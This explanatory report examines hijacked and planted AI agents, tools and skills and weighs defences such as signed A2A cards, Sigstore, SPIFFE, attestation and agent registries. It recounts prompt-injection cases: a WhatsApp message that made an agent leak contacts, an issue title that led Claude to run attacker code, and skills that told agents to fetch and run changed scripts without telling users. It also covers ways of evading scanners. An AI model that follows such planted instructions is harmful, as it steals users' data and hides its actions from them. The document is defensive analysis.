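An honest agent can also misbehave because of something it reads. Invariant's second experiment used the same trusted WhatsApp server but no malicious one. The attacker only sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the model read the user's recent chats, it followed those instructions and leaked the user's contacts.

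The text from the first experiment worked here only after the researchers adapted it to look like part of the server's normal output. They found this kind of attack slightly harder to carry out, and suggested that models may give less weight to a tool's output than to its description.

In the second experiment, the server's files and tool descriptions were still the ones the user had approved, so comparing them with saved copies would have shown no change. Reinstalling the server wouldn't have helped either, because the model could read the same message again the next time it opened the chats.

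## Where have planted or replaced agents been found in practice?

At least twice, attackers have replaced a trusted component by publishing a new release under its usual name. One attacker was the component's own publisher, and the other used a stolen token. Attackers have also planted hundreds of malicious skills in a marketplace for one popular AI agent. Most of these components were tools or skills rather than complete worker agents, and the published accounts describe people, not planners, choosing them. Other well-known cases were demonstrations by security companies, although one ran on real users' computers.

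### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service for sending email from software. An independent software engineer published an MCP server on npm called postmark-mcp, which lets an AI assistant send email through Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the engineer had copied the code from Postmark's official GitHub project and kept the project's name.

The first fifteen versions worked as advertised, and developers recommended the package to their colleagues. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address on a domain that Koi linked to the engineer. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates this release to September 17, 2025. The emails still reached their intended recipients, so the assistant had no error to report.

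Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version because its behavior had changed, and the company's researchers then found the added line. They published their report on September 25, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The engineer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations but didn't affect existing ones, so Koi told users to uninstall the package and change any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

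Koi guessed at the damage by starting from 1,500 downloads a week and assuming that 20% were in active use, which gave 300 organizations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the engineer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 copies daily. This estimate counts every active download as a separate organization, although one organization can download a package many times. ThaiCERT puts the total at just over 1,643 downloads, slightly more than one week's worth at Koi's rate. The number of people whose emails were copied could be much smaller than Koi's estimate suggests.

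The case combines planting and replacement. Postmark's *Security Alert* describes the package as a fake that exploited the company's name, and says that Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm. Postmark's own documentation did not mention the package. For people who already used the package, the attack was a rug pull, because a version that stole their email replaced one that worked properly.

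Postmark describes a plan to build trust and then exploit it, whereas Koi leaves open whether the engineer was honest at first. Either way, a company could have gone back to an earlier version, since Koi reported nothing wrong with those, but it would still have been running code from someone who had stolen its email.

### The compromised release of Cline

On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program for Cline, an AI coding agent. Programmers who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for. Because Cline is itself an agent, this case fits the definition of agent hijacking more closely than one involving an email tool.

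Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the exposure of the token to another AI agent. In December 2025, Cline had set up an automated job in which Claude, Anthropic's model, read new issues (bug reports and requests) on the project's GitHub page. The token could then have leaked as follows:

1. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. An attacker could therefore write an issue title that tricked Claude into running the attacker's code.
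2. The machine had limited permissions, but the job shared a cache of temporary files with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. The attacker could flood the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, and then put altered files in their place.
3. The nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code. That job had access to the tokens for publishing Cline.

Prompt injection against one agent thus made it possible to hijack another. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1, but Cline didn't deal with it until Khan made it public on February 9. Cline then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong one for npm. The management page showed no active tokens, so Cline believed it had finished. The exposed token still worked, and someone used it eight days later.

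The malicious release differed from the previous one only in a settings file, which had a new version number and a script that installed OpenClaw. Cline's main program was byte-for-byte identical, so comparing its digest with the old one would not have revealed the change. A useful check would have had to cover the whole package.

Cline published a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours after the attack began. In its account, Cline doesn't say who first noticed the compromised release or how many people installed it. ThreatCluster's *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised, Installs OpenClaw on Developer Machines*, a summary of a story in The Register, reports over 4,000 downloads.

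The company describes the impact as low, because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and nobody took users' data. But the attacker could have used the same script to install a program that stole passwords.

Cline then checked every release published on npm and three marketplaces for its editor extensions since the vulnerable job began, and found no other unauthorized versions. It stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each new release now carries a cryptographic record of the source code and the automated job that produced it.

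### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw users can add skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes these skills as packages of written instructions with broad access to the user's computer. A malicious skill can direct the agent through its instructions without needing to exploit a software flaw, and the agent acts with whatever access its user has given it.

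Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in February. Of these, 335 included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was really Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers. The malicious skills posed as tools such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube video summariser. Koi's researcher found them with help from his own OpenClaw assistant, according to SC Media.

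Unit 42 found that some skills sent Mac users to a public text-sharing page. The attackers could edit that page to deliver a different program without changing the published skill, even after someone had reviewed the skill and found it harmless.

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary widely. Koi's figure is 12% of the marketplace. Bitdefender, another security company, reported that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed malicious payloads in 76 (1.9%), eight of which were still available. Snyk counted payloads in the skills' written instructions and had people confirm them, which may explain part of the difference. All three figures are percentages of skills, so they don't show how many people became victims.

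ClawHub responded by screening skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and its own ClawScan. Even so, Unit 42 found five malicious skills still available between February and May 2026:

- Two skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for financial traders, and delivered a program that steals data from Macs. They used almost the same fake prerequisite as the earlier campaign, but one received a passing verdict and the other no verdict at all.
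- *omnicogg* put its malicious instructions at the start of a file and followed them with 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip files that large. JFrog, another security company, had disclosed this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.
- *money-radar* offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and told the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission.
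- *letssendit* got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator then bought a new digital token at the lowest price before distributing any to the agents.

The publisher of *money-radar* could change the agent's advice at any time after installation by editing the list. The user would see financial advice from their own assistant, with no sign that the publisher had changed it. A planner that relied on such an agent could pass the biased advice on to the rest of the system.

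OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts that Unit 42 named. ClawHub also added NVIDIA's analysis tool to its screening in June. Unit 42 doesn't say how many people had installed the five skills.

A larger campaign affected skills.sh, a registry of skills run by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, describes findings by the security company Zenity Labs. Attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. Once the copies had many installations, the attackers added instructions to steal passwords and access keys. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installations, but that figure includes repeat installations by the same user, and Zenity couldn't determine how many people had lost data. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, but anyone who had already installed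 them had to delete their own copies.

### AIR's experiment

In June 2026, the security company AIR reported that, as an experiment, it had got about 26,000 agents to run a script from a web page it controlled. According to The Hacker News (2026), the script only sent the user's email address to AIR. But the people who installed the skill involved were real users and apparently didn't know they were taking part.

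The experiment began with a skill that claimed to design web pages using Stitch, a tool from Google. AIR said that it had prepared everything in less than an hour. The rest of the attack took longer:

1. AIR submitted the skill to a collection of 156 skills on GitHub. The collection had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users award to projects they like. Its maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, so it seemed to share the whole collection's popularity.
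2. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, who installed it.
3. The skill directed agents to a web address for instructions on setting up Stitch. AIR owned the address, but at first it led to Google's real documentation.
4. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that it told agents to download and run the script.

Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by skills.sh, had all rated the skill safe. They examined the files in the package and didn't account for possible changes to the linked page. Pinning the skill to one version would not have helped either, since its files did not change.

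Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked AIR's report against GitHub records. The skill told the agent to treat the linked documentation as authoritative, install whatever it needed and avoid troubling the user with the details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might give the same instructions for a new tool that changes often. Only the web address was wrong, and a user would have had to know Google's real address to notice. The skill's file was still in the collection in September 2026, three months after AIR published its report.

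Hoppe could confirm how the skill worked, but not how many agents it reached. The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR, which was about to launch its own marketplace of vetted skills and used the report to promote it. AIR also claims that it could have taken full control of every agent, which The Hacker News treats as unconfirmed. The method is easier to believe because Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier, and criminals had been using the same trick for months.

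AIR later described an attack that didn't require advertising a skill. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* reports that AIR found 925 available skills that relied on dead web links. By registering the abandoned addresses, AIR gained control of about 134,000 agents that had installed those skills. This resembles the takeover of abandoned GitHub accounts, except that the attacker takes over a page the skill depends on instead of the skill itself. Sequoia has invested in AIR, so this number warrants as much caution as the first.

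### AgentSmith and the Smithery flaw

The postmark-mcp, ClawHub and AIR cases involved additions to an agent the user already had. AgentSmith, a flaw in a service from the software company LangChain, involved complete agents. LangChain runs a public hub where people share prompts and agents, and Noma Security found that someone could upload an agent preconfigured with its own proxy server, which would pass messages between the agent and its LLM (The Hacker News, 2025).

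If a company adopted such an agent to answer customers' questions, the agent might do its job well, but every question would pass through the attacker's server on its way to the model, along with the company's API key. The attacker could copy this information or alter the model's replies. The problem would be in the agent's settings, so testing its answers might not reveal it.

*Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025) reports that Noma's own researchers demonstrated the attack. The demonstration shows what a planted agent could have done, but does not show that criminals had planted one. The flaw received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

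LangChain dealt with the problem within eight days of learning about it. The hub now warns users who try to copy an agent with a custom proxy, and shows a warning on the agent's page. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* quotes a company statement that the flaw affected only people who had actively chosen malicious public prompts, a small part of its user base. The warnings rely on a person to decide, so a planner that copied agents automatically would need a rule for handling them.

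The Smithery flaw could have let an attacker replace thousands of hosted MCP servers at once, including ones that users had chosen carefully, but GitGuardian apparently found it before any attacker did.

### Who made the choice?

| Case | Type | What happened | Who chose the component | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | real attack | the publisher replaced a working version | developers | more than 1,643 downloads in total |
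| Cline 2.3.0 | real attack | someone with a stolen token replaced the agent's release | programmers | over 4,000 downloads |
| ClawHub skills | real attacks | attackers planted skills | OpenClaw users | 341 skills in Koi's audit |
| AIR's skill | experiment | AIR planted a skill, then changed a page it relied on | people who saw an advertisement | about 26,000 agents, by AIR's count |
| AgentSmith | demonstration | Noma showed that someone could plant an agent | users of a public hub | a small part of LangChain's users, by its own account |
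| Smithery flaw | near miss | an attacker could have replaced servers | users of the hosted servers | more than 3,000 servers |

The ClawHub entry in the fourth column is the least certain. The reports describe users looking for skills and installing them, but SC Media says OpenClaw agents can also install skills, so some agents may have added a malicious one without being told which to use.

None of the cases involves a planner choosing a malicious agent by itself or an attacker replacing a remote A2A agent. The malicious card that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found on the open web was meant to influence planners' choices, but their survey didn't cover whether any planner had acted on it.

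In several cases, an LLM made the attack easier after a person had chosen to install a tool or skill. Assistants kept sending email through postmark-mcp with no sign that anything was wrong. AIR's users agreed to install a skill, but their agents fetched the changed page and followed its instructions. A person who had to read that page and run the script by hand would have had another chance to notice the attack.

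These cases can't show how common attacks on planners or remote agents are. Koi and Cline could both examine the package's files, but the caller of a remote agent can't examine the agent's files, so a similar attack there could go unnoticed for much longer. Remote agents are also fewer, at least in public, since ClawHub alone had far more skills than the open web had agent cards.

The postmark-mcp package used the name of a trusted company, and AIR's skill mentioned Google. Such names also influenced the LLMs in Faghih and colleagues' experiments, so an attacker might not have to change much to target planners.

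## What does a digital signature on an agent prove?

The postmark-mcp package used the name of a company that didn't publish it. An attacker can easily copy a name, a logo or a whole agent card. A digital signature is much harder to fake because only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

A publisher who wants to sign files first generates two linked keys. The private key stays secret, and the public key goes to anyone who wants it. To sign a text m, the publisher's software computes its digest h(m) and combines this with the private key:

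s = Sign(private key, h(m))

The receiver gets the text and the signature s, computes the digest again and runs a second calculation:

Verify(public key, h(m), s) = valid or invalid

The check passes only if the matching private key produced the signature s from the same digest, so it fails if anyone has changed the text. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one on today's computers.

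A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. It doesn't prove who that was, whether the text is true, or whether it still describes the agent.

### How providers sign an A2A card

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives agent cards an optional field for signatures, in an existing format called JSON Web Signature (JWS). Signing JSON takes some care because two programs can write the same card with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and the digests then won't match. According to the documentation of *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software library for A2A, common tools in the programming languages Rust and Python do order fields differently. The provider's software therefore puts the card into a standard form first:

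1. It leaves out the signatures field, which can't be part of the text it signs, and any optional fields that nobody set. Required fields stay, even if they are empty.
2. It sorts the fields by name, removes unnecessary spaces and writes numbers and text in one fixed way. These rules come from another internet standard, RFC 8785.
3. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and gives the key an identifier. The header can also include a web address where verifiers can download the public key.
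4. It encodes the header and the card, joins them with a dot and signs the result.
5. It puts the header and the signature into the card's signatures field.

The planner's software repeats the first two steps on the card it receives, finds the public key and checks the signature. (The specification's checklist for verifiers tells them to remove fields with default values, without repeating the exception for required fields. A program that followed the checklist literally might delete an empty description that the signer had kept, and so reject a genuine card.)

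Signing a card and checking its signature are both optional. The specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card, but according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an unsigned card still met the specification on November 2, 2026. AG2, a framework for building agents, has separate settings for signing and checking, and AG2's *Card Signing* describes both as opt-in.

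An attacker who can alter a signed card can also delete its signature, which leaves a valid unsigned card. A planner that checks signatures only when they are present would accept it. To benefit from signing, the planner has to reject unsigned cards, or at least keep a record of which providers normally sign theirs.

### Where does the public key come from?

The planner can download the key from the address in the signature's header, or look it up in a store of keys that its operator already trusts.

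Whoever wrote the card also chose the address where the planner looks for the key. An attacker can generate a new key pair, sign a malicious card with the private key, and put the public key online. If the planner downloads keys from any address it receives, the malicious card will pass the check. The operator therefore needs a policy. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* lists what it must cover: which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys, which algorithms to allow, and what to do when someone revokes a key or a card.

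A common policy is to accept keys that come from the provider's own domain. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes the same arrangement in another protocol that automated programs use to identify themselves to websites. Each program signs its requests, and its operator publishes the public key at a fixed location on a domain. In the four attacks below, the travel planner requires a signature and gets the key from the provider's domain.

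### Four attacks on the travel planner

**A host alters the card.** Suppose the hotel agent's provider lets another company host its card. This is realistic, since Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, found that most of the companies in a series of reviews had a generic card served by the platform that hosts their documentation. Someone at the host changes the address in the card so that bookings go to a different server. The signature no longer matches the card, and they can't create a valid new one without the provider's private key, so the planner rejects the card.

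Encryption alone would not have caught this, because HTTPS protects the card only in transit from the host to the planner. HTTPS does protect against interception, which is why the software company Red Hat wrote in August 2025 that it may be enough for some deployments.

The signature protects against a break-in at the machine that serves the card only if that machine doesn't hold the private key. Bernstein's *Persistent agent-card keystore*, the documentation of a program that coordinates agents, describes a private key stored on the disk of the machine that signs the card. If the same machine also serves the card, an attacker who breaks into it can probably take the key and sign whatever they like.

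A dishonest host could also serve an old card with its original signature. The specification doesn't require a date in the signature's header, so the old card stays valid as long as its key does. If the old card lists an address the provider has since given up, an attacker who has acquired that address would receive the bookings.

**A provider signs a false card.** The attacker claims on the card that their hotel agent is right 99.8% of the time, then signs the card with their own key. The signature is valid because the card comes from the attacker and nobody has changed it. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) points out that neither the A2A protocol nor the registry requires proof of the abilities a card lists. A signature doesn't supply that proof because, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note, it establishes only who published the card.

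The lookalike cards in A2ASecBench would also pass a signature check if whoever made them had signed them. The check would expose a lookalike only if the planner already knew which key belonged to the genuine agent.

If an attacker changes the payment agent's code but not its card, the card's signature is still valid. The signature covers only the card, which is the provider's description of the agent.

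An attacker who acquires the payment provider's domain can generate new keys, sign a new card and publish the new public key in place of the old one. The planner downloads the card and the key from the usual domain, and the signature check passes.

### What would close the gaps?

Four additions to ordinary card signing could help. The planner could get the provider's key from somewhere other than the provider's domain, or require a signature recorded in a public log. It could also ask for a credential that belongs to the running program, or for a report from the server's processor about the code the server has loaded. The table shows which of the four attacks each addition would detect if the planner requires it.

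| Attack | Key from the provider's domain | Key from elsewhere | Public log | Program credential | Hardware report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| host alters the card | yes | yes | yes | yes | no, it covers code |
| provider signs a false card | no | no | no | no | no |
| code changes behind the card | no | no | no | only if the code runs under another account | yes, if the planner knows the right digest |
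| attacker takes over the domain | no | yes | yes, if the planner expects a particular signer | yes, if the planner already trusts the provider's issuer | yes, if the planner knows the right digest |

None of them helps with a false card, which needs the screening or testing described earlier.

### Keys from outside the domain

A company that has used a payment agent for a year can keep its own copy of the provider's public key. *A2A security*, a guide from Tyk, which sells software for managing network traffic, recommends accepting a changed card automatically only if it is signed with the same key or with a new key that has a documented link to the old one. The guide recommends that a person review any other change. After the domain takeover, the attacker's card would be signed with an unfamiliar key, so the planner would stop before sending the attacker any payments.

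A saved key is no use for a hotel agent that the planner found a moment ago. For strangers, someone else has to vouch for the key. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes an identity card that a global registry signs with its own root key:

identity card = Sign_registry(agent's identifier, agent's public key, maximum permissions)

The identifier depends on the developer, the code package and the place where the agent runs. An attacker who took over the domain could not produce a new identity card without the registry's key. How the registry decides which developer owns which name is a separate problem. Anyone who stole the registry's root key could create an identity for any agent. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, shows how the protocol that Rijo describes can be less centralised, by letting a website import keys from several lists.

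A provider can also publish its public key in DNS. In Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof*, the agent must then prove that it holds the matching private key. This would stop an attacker who had broken into the web server but not the DNS account, unless the private key was on the web server. It would not stop an attacker who had acquired the whole domain. Agent Community also says that the proof shows only that the agent holds the key, and doesn't identify the program that is running.

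The main difficulty with signatures is looking after the keys. If a provider loses its private key, it can no longer prove that it is the same provider, and a careless change of key looks just like an attack to a planner. According to Bernstein's documentation, generating a new key at every restart would break the checks of clients that had saved the old one. A2A allows several signatures on one card, so a provider can sign with both keys while its clients switch to the new one.

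Many providers will have to go through this at least once. *The Post-Quantum Transition, Protocol by Protocol* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST will deprecate two families of algorithms, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, after 2030 because of the threat from quantum computers. Both example algorithms in the A2A specification belong to these families.

A saved key also offers no protection if an attacker steals the matching private key. The attacker's cards would then have valid signatures until the provider noticed the theft and told its customers.

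### Public logs of signatures

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, reduces the risk of theft by making each private key useful for only a few minutes. In a typical case, it works like this:

1. The automated job that builds a release proves to Sigstore which project it belongs to.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this project to a new public key. The certificate expires within minutes.
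3. The job signs the release and throws away the private key.
4. The certificate and signature go into a public log. Anyone can read the log, and its design makes it obvious if someone removes or changes an entry.

The receiver checks that the expected project made the signature while the certificate was valid, and doesn't need a saved key to do this. The publisher can watch the log for signatures it didn't make. *Who's really calling?* (Red Hat, 2026) describes a plan to sign agent cards this way, as part of the company's work on a tool called Kagenti.

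In the attack on Cline, someone used a stolen token to publish the malicious release, so a client that required a signature from Cline's own release job would have rejected it. But the original weakness also let an attacker run code inside one of Cline's publishing jobs, and a signature made there would have looked genuine. Red Hat presents Sigstore as a way to deal with compromised build systems, but Sigstore works only if the attacker's card comes from outside the approved system.

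Users also have to trust Sigstore and the service that confirms each project's identity. Outsiders can see in the log what a publisher signs and when, which some companies would rather keep private, and someone has to monitor the log to catch false entries. The log also can't prove which code a remote agent is running. Even if it shows that the payment provider released a harmless version on Monday, the provider's server could be running something else on Tuesday.

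### Credentials for the running program

SPIFFE is a standard for giving identities to running programs, and SPIRE is software that checks programs and issues those identities. In May 2026, Red Hat proposed combining them with A2A's card signatures for agents that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines.

When an agent starts, a helper program obtains a certificate from SPIRE and uses the matching private key to sign the agent's card. The signature includes the certificate and the chain of certificates behind it, so a verifier doesn't need to download a key from an address in the card. Kagenti checks the signature and the chain, then compares the identity in the certificate with the one approved for that card. If they differ, Kagenti can either record a warning and carry on, or mark the card as untrusted and restrict the agent's network traffic.

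Suppose an attacker gets into the travel company's systems and starts a program whose card is a copy of the payment agent's. The program runs under a different account, so SPIRE gives it a different identity and Kagenti detects the mismatch. An ordinary card signature might not have exposed the fake agent, because the attacker could have copied the genuine signature along with the card.

The identity in the certificate consists of a trust domain, a namespace (a section of the Kubernetes system) and a service account. It records where the program runs and under which account, but not what code the program contains. An attacker who can install new code under the payment agent's account would still receive a valid certificate.

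The method also depends on who runs SPIRE. A company can use it to check its own agents. But if an unknown provider runs the payment agent on its own machines, that provider also controls the certificates, and the travel company again has to rely on the provider's word. Companies that don't already use Kubernetes and SPIRE would have to set up and maintain both, and Red Hat doesn't promise to include the work in a supported product.

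### Proof of the code itself

Hardware attestation comes closest to answering the question that the caller of a remote agent really has, which is what code the other machine is running. Some server processors, including models from Intel and AMD, can load a program into a protected area, compute its digest and sign a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The caller sends a random number n, and the processor returns

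report = Sign(processor's key, h(code), n)

The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report. The caller checks the manufacturer's signature and compares h(code) with the digest of a version that someone has reviewed. If an attacker had added a few lines to copy card numbers, the digest would be different.

A dishonest provider could keep an unmodified copy of the program running just to produce reports, and send the real payments to another machine. To prevent this, the report also has to cover the public key that protects the caller's connection, so that only the program described in the report can read the card number.

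This is the most demanding of the four methods. The provider needs suitable hardware, and an independent party must be able to inspect the code and reproduce its digest. Every update changes the digest and requires another review. The caller has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into such protected areas. None of the fourteen fields in an A2A card is meant for a hardware report, so the provider and caller would have to agree on an extension.

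Even a correct report covers only what was loaded. Many agents send their requests to a language model on another company's servers, and that model can change without affecting the agent's digest. A digest also wouldn't have shown that the web page in AIR's experiment had changed, and it can't reveal prompt injection.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes a way for outsiders to check an agent's outputs without trusting the machine that hosts it. It extends the agent card into an identity document that lists the agent's model and tools and the information needed to check proofs about each, such as a notary's public key. The agent's identifier is a digest of this document, so changing the declared model or tools changes the identifier. A payment agent's customers could then verify that a result came from the declared components, but the proof would probably not reveal that the host had also kept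 a copy of a customer's card number.

### Why sign at all?

A signature still lets the planner's owner block agents by their signing key. If three hotel agents on three domains turn out to be fraudulent and the same key signed all their cards, the owner can block that key everywhere at once. The publisher would then need a new key for a fourth agent.

Anyone can generate a new key for free, however, so blocking works well only if the planner ignores publishers it doesn't know. That rule puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) raises the same problem for blockchain registries of agents' identities and reputations, where requiring agents to build up a reputation gives established ones an advantage.

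A signed card is also evidence of what a provider promised. If the hotel provider promised to cover every hotel in San Francisco, a customer who kept the card can show this, and the provider would have trouble denying it without claiming that someone had stolen its key. This matters most if the key belongs to a company with an address and a reputation to lose. A signed card is less useful against secret theft. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that private data can be hard to trace back to the agent that leaked it, so a travel company might know who published each of its agents and still not know which one had sold customers' payment card numbers.

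Signing also makes several kinds of hijacking harder, and it takes little effort. An attacker who breaks into a host or a registry must also obtain the provider's key, if the provider stores it elsewhere. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the official software kits for A2A include functions for signing and checking cards, so providers don't have to write their own.

### How many cards have signatures?

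Pico's *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F* examined public cards on May 9, 2026. Seventeen of them had no signature, and none of their providers published keys for checking one. The other card, which got the top grade, belonged to AgentLair, the company behind the audit, which has a product to promote. This is the only available count, and the sample is small.

A result of zero in a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true share of up to about 18% (95% Wilson interval), but this sample wasn't random. It came from one registry and some web searches, and left out cards in an older format that crashed the tool. The tool may also have searched for the wrong field name. Pico advises providers to add a field called "card_signature", but the A2A specification calls it "signatures". If the tool searched only for "card_signature", it would have missed the signatures on any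 card that followed the specification.

Larger surveys don't show how many agent cards are signed. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues published no figure for signatures in their survey. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an online directory, lists 421 providers with cards, of which 258 conform to version 1.0 of the specification, but unsigned cards can also conform.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) looked at 30 widely used agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests to websites, which lets the sites identify it. A card signature instead identifies the publisher of an agent that offers a service, but the finding still suggests that signing of any kind was rare among agents when the index appeared in February.

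The number of planners that check card signatures is unknown. It matters just as much, because a signature can't stop an attacker if no planner checks it.

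## What can a registry of agents vouch for?

A registry can vouch for the key of an agent that a planner has only just found. Some registries also call their agents "verified" or "trusted", and those words can mean several things. An operator could vouch for any of the following:

1. The publisher controls the account or domain in the agent's name.
2. The listed version has not changed since its publication.
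3. Someone has reviewed the agent.
4. The agent behaves as its description claims.

| What the registry confirms | Effect on agent confusion | Effect on agent hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| ownership of the name | stops an impostor from using the genuine publisher's full name, but not a similar one | stops outsiders from publishing a new version, but not someone who has taken over the account or domain |
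| unchanged version | none, because a malicious agent can stay exactly as it was | exposes altered files or an altered card, but not changed code on a provider's server |
| review | keeps out agents whose faults a reviewer can find | helps only if someone reviews each new version before users get it |
| behavior | would expose false claims | would expose a replacement that acts differently, if the checks continue after admission |

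Users care most about the last of these, which is also the hardest to confirm.

### The official MCP Registry

The MCP project's own registry lists tool servers rather than complete agents, but its records are public, so researchers can study it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. The registry is still in preview, and its operators warn that they may reset its data before the full launch.

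Publishers have to log in before they can list a server. Model Context Protocol's guide to authentication describes three ways to do so: through GitHub, a record in a domain's DNS, or a file on the domain's website. The login determines which name they can publish under. A GitHub user called alice can publish only under "io.github.alice", and the owner of example.com only under "com.example". Only an owner of a GitHub organization can publish under the organization's name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so an attacker who broke into one member's account could have overwritten the organization's entries.

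This check would have stopped the engineer behind postmark-mcp from listing it under Postmark's domain, but it would still have allowed an entry labeled with the engineer's own GitHub name followed by "postmark-mcp". A planner would have to know which name belonged to the company.

The operators check little else in advance. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, they leave security scanning to package repositories such as npm and to aggregators (marketplaces and other services that copy the registry's entries). The rules cover some forms of agent confusion. Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* forbids publishers from implying a false connection with another company, and *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* treats a server as spam if its description is full of marketing copy unrelated to what it does. But the same policy warns users to expect "minimal-to-no moderation".

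The operators apparently don't enforce all of these rules. The policy provides for removing servers that don't work, but many remain listed. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 npm servers at random and tried to connect to each. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, and 37.5% never started. Most of the others needed credentials. A listing is clearly no evidence that anyone has tried the server, though a broken server isn't necessarily malicious.

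The registry does slightly better at keeping versions unchanged. Once a publisher has listed a version, its entry is generally fixed except for a status field. But the entry only points to a package or a web address, and it leaves out the descriptions of the server's tools, which are what an LLM reads. A publisher can also list a new version that points somewhere else. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one:

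- 51.1% had changed their description, packages or addresses.
- 40.6% had made at least one change that left all their identifiers the same. About nine in ten of these had rewritten their description.
- 4.2%, or 370 servers, had moved a remote address to a different host while keeping their name.

Kraishan believes that most of the 370 moves were routine. But neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a company changing its hosting service from an attacker taking over. Kraishan recommends that registries treat a new host as a change that requires users to give their approval again.

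When the operators withdraw a bad server, they set its status to "deleted" but usually leave its entry readable. User applications aren't meant to read the official registry directly, so they have to get the new status from an aggregator. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* calls for aggregators to fetch new data about once an hour and recommends that they keep each server's status up to date. An aggregator may then remove the deleted server from its index or keep it. The guide provides no way to warn people who have already installed the server, a problem that also arose after the engineer deleted postmark-mcp from npm.

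### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a proposal for a registry of agents based on domain names. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe how a provider registers:

1. The provider submits a domain, a version number, at least one address for the agent and a request for a certificate.
2. A registration authority checks that the provider controls the domain.
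3. The authority arranges two certificates. One secures connections to the domain, and the other ties the provider's key to a name that includes the version, such as ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com.
4. The authority records the registration in a public log that makes later alterations detectable.

The provider must register again whenever the agent's software or capabilities change. If a payment agent's provider follows this rule, customers can see each new version in the log. But an attacker who breaks into the server can change the code without registering anything. The authority never sees the code, so the log proves only which version the provider declared and when.

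Courtney and colleagues begin with two dangers that the minimum registration doesn't remove. The first is an attacker who sets up an invoicing agent on a domain that resembles a supplier's. The attacker would pass the domain check because they control that domain, and stronger proof of identity, such as a certificate that names a legal organization, is optional. The second is a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. The draft leaves proof of the running code to future work.

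ANS has a more developed system for withdrawing agents than the MCP Registry. Independent monitors compare an agent's DNS records and metadata with the log. If several monitors report a mismatch, the authority checks it and publishes a suppression notice. Search services that follow the log then remove the agent. The authority can later lift a suppression, but a revocation is permanent. Requiring several reports makes it harder for a competitor to have an honest agent removed, but probably also gives a real attacker more time.

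A planner looking for a new payment agent would no longer find a suppressed one, but a planner that already had the agent's address would have to consult the log to learn of the suppression. The draft lets clients choose among three levels of checking. At the lowest level, the client checks only the ordinary web certificate and would miss the suppression.

The authority also has to revoke an agent's registration if a different provider later registers an agent on the same domain. This could expose an attacker who has bought a lapsed domain. It would be less useful against someone who had broken into the provider's DNS account, because the registered owner would stay the same.

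The draft was due to expire on October 15, 2026, but work on ANS continues. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took on the project in November with support from eleven organizations. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* still describes the specifications as drafts. The domain company GoDaddy already runs a registry based on them, but its public introduction does not give the number of agents.

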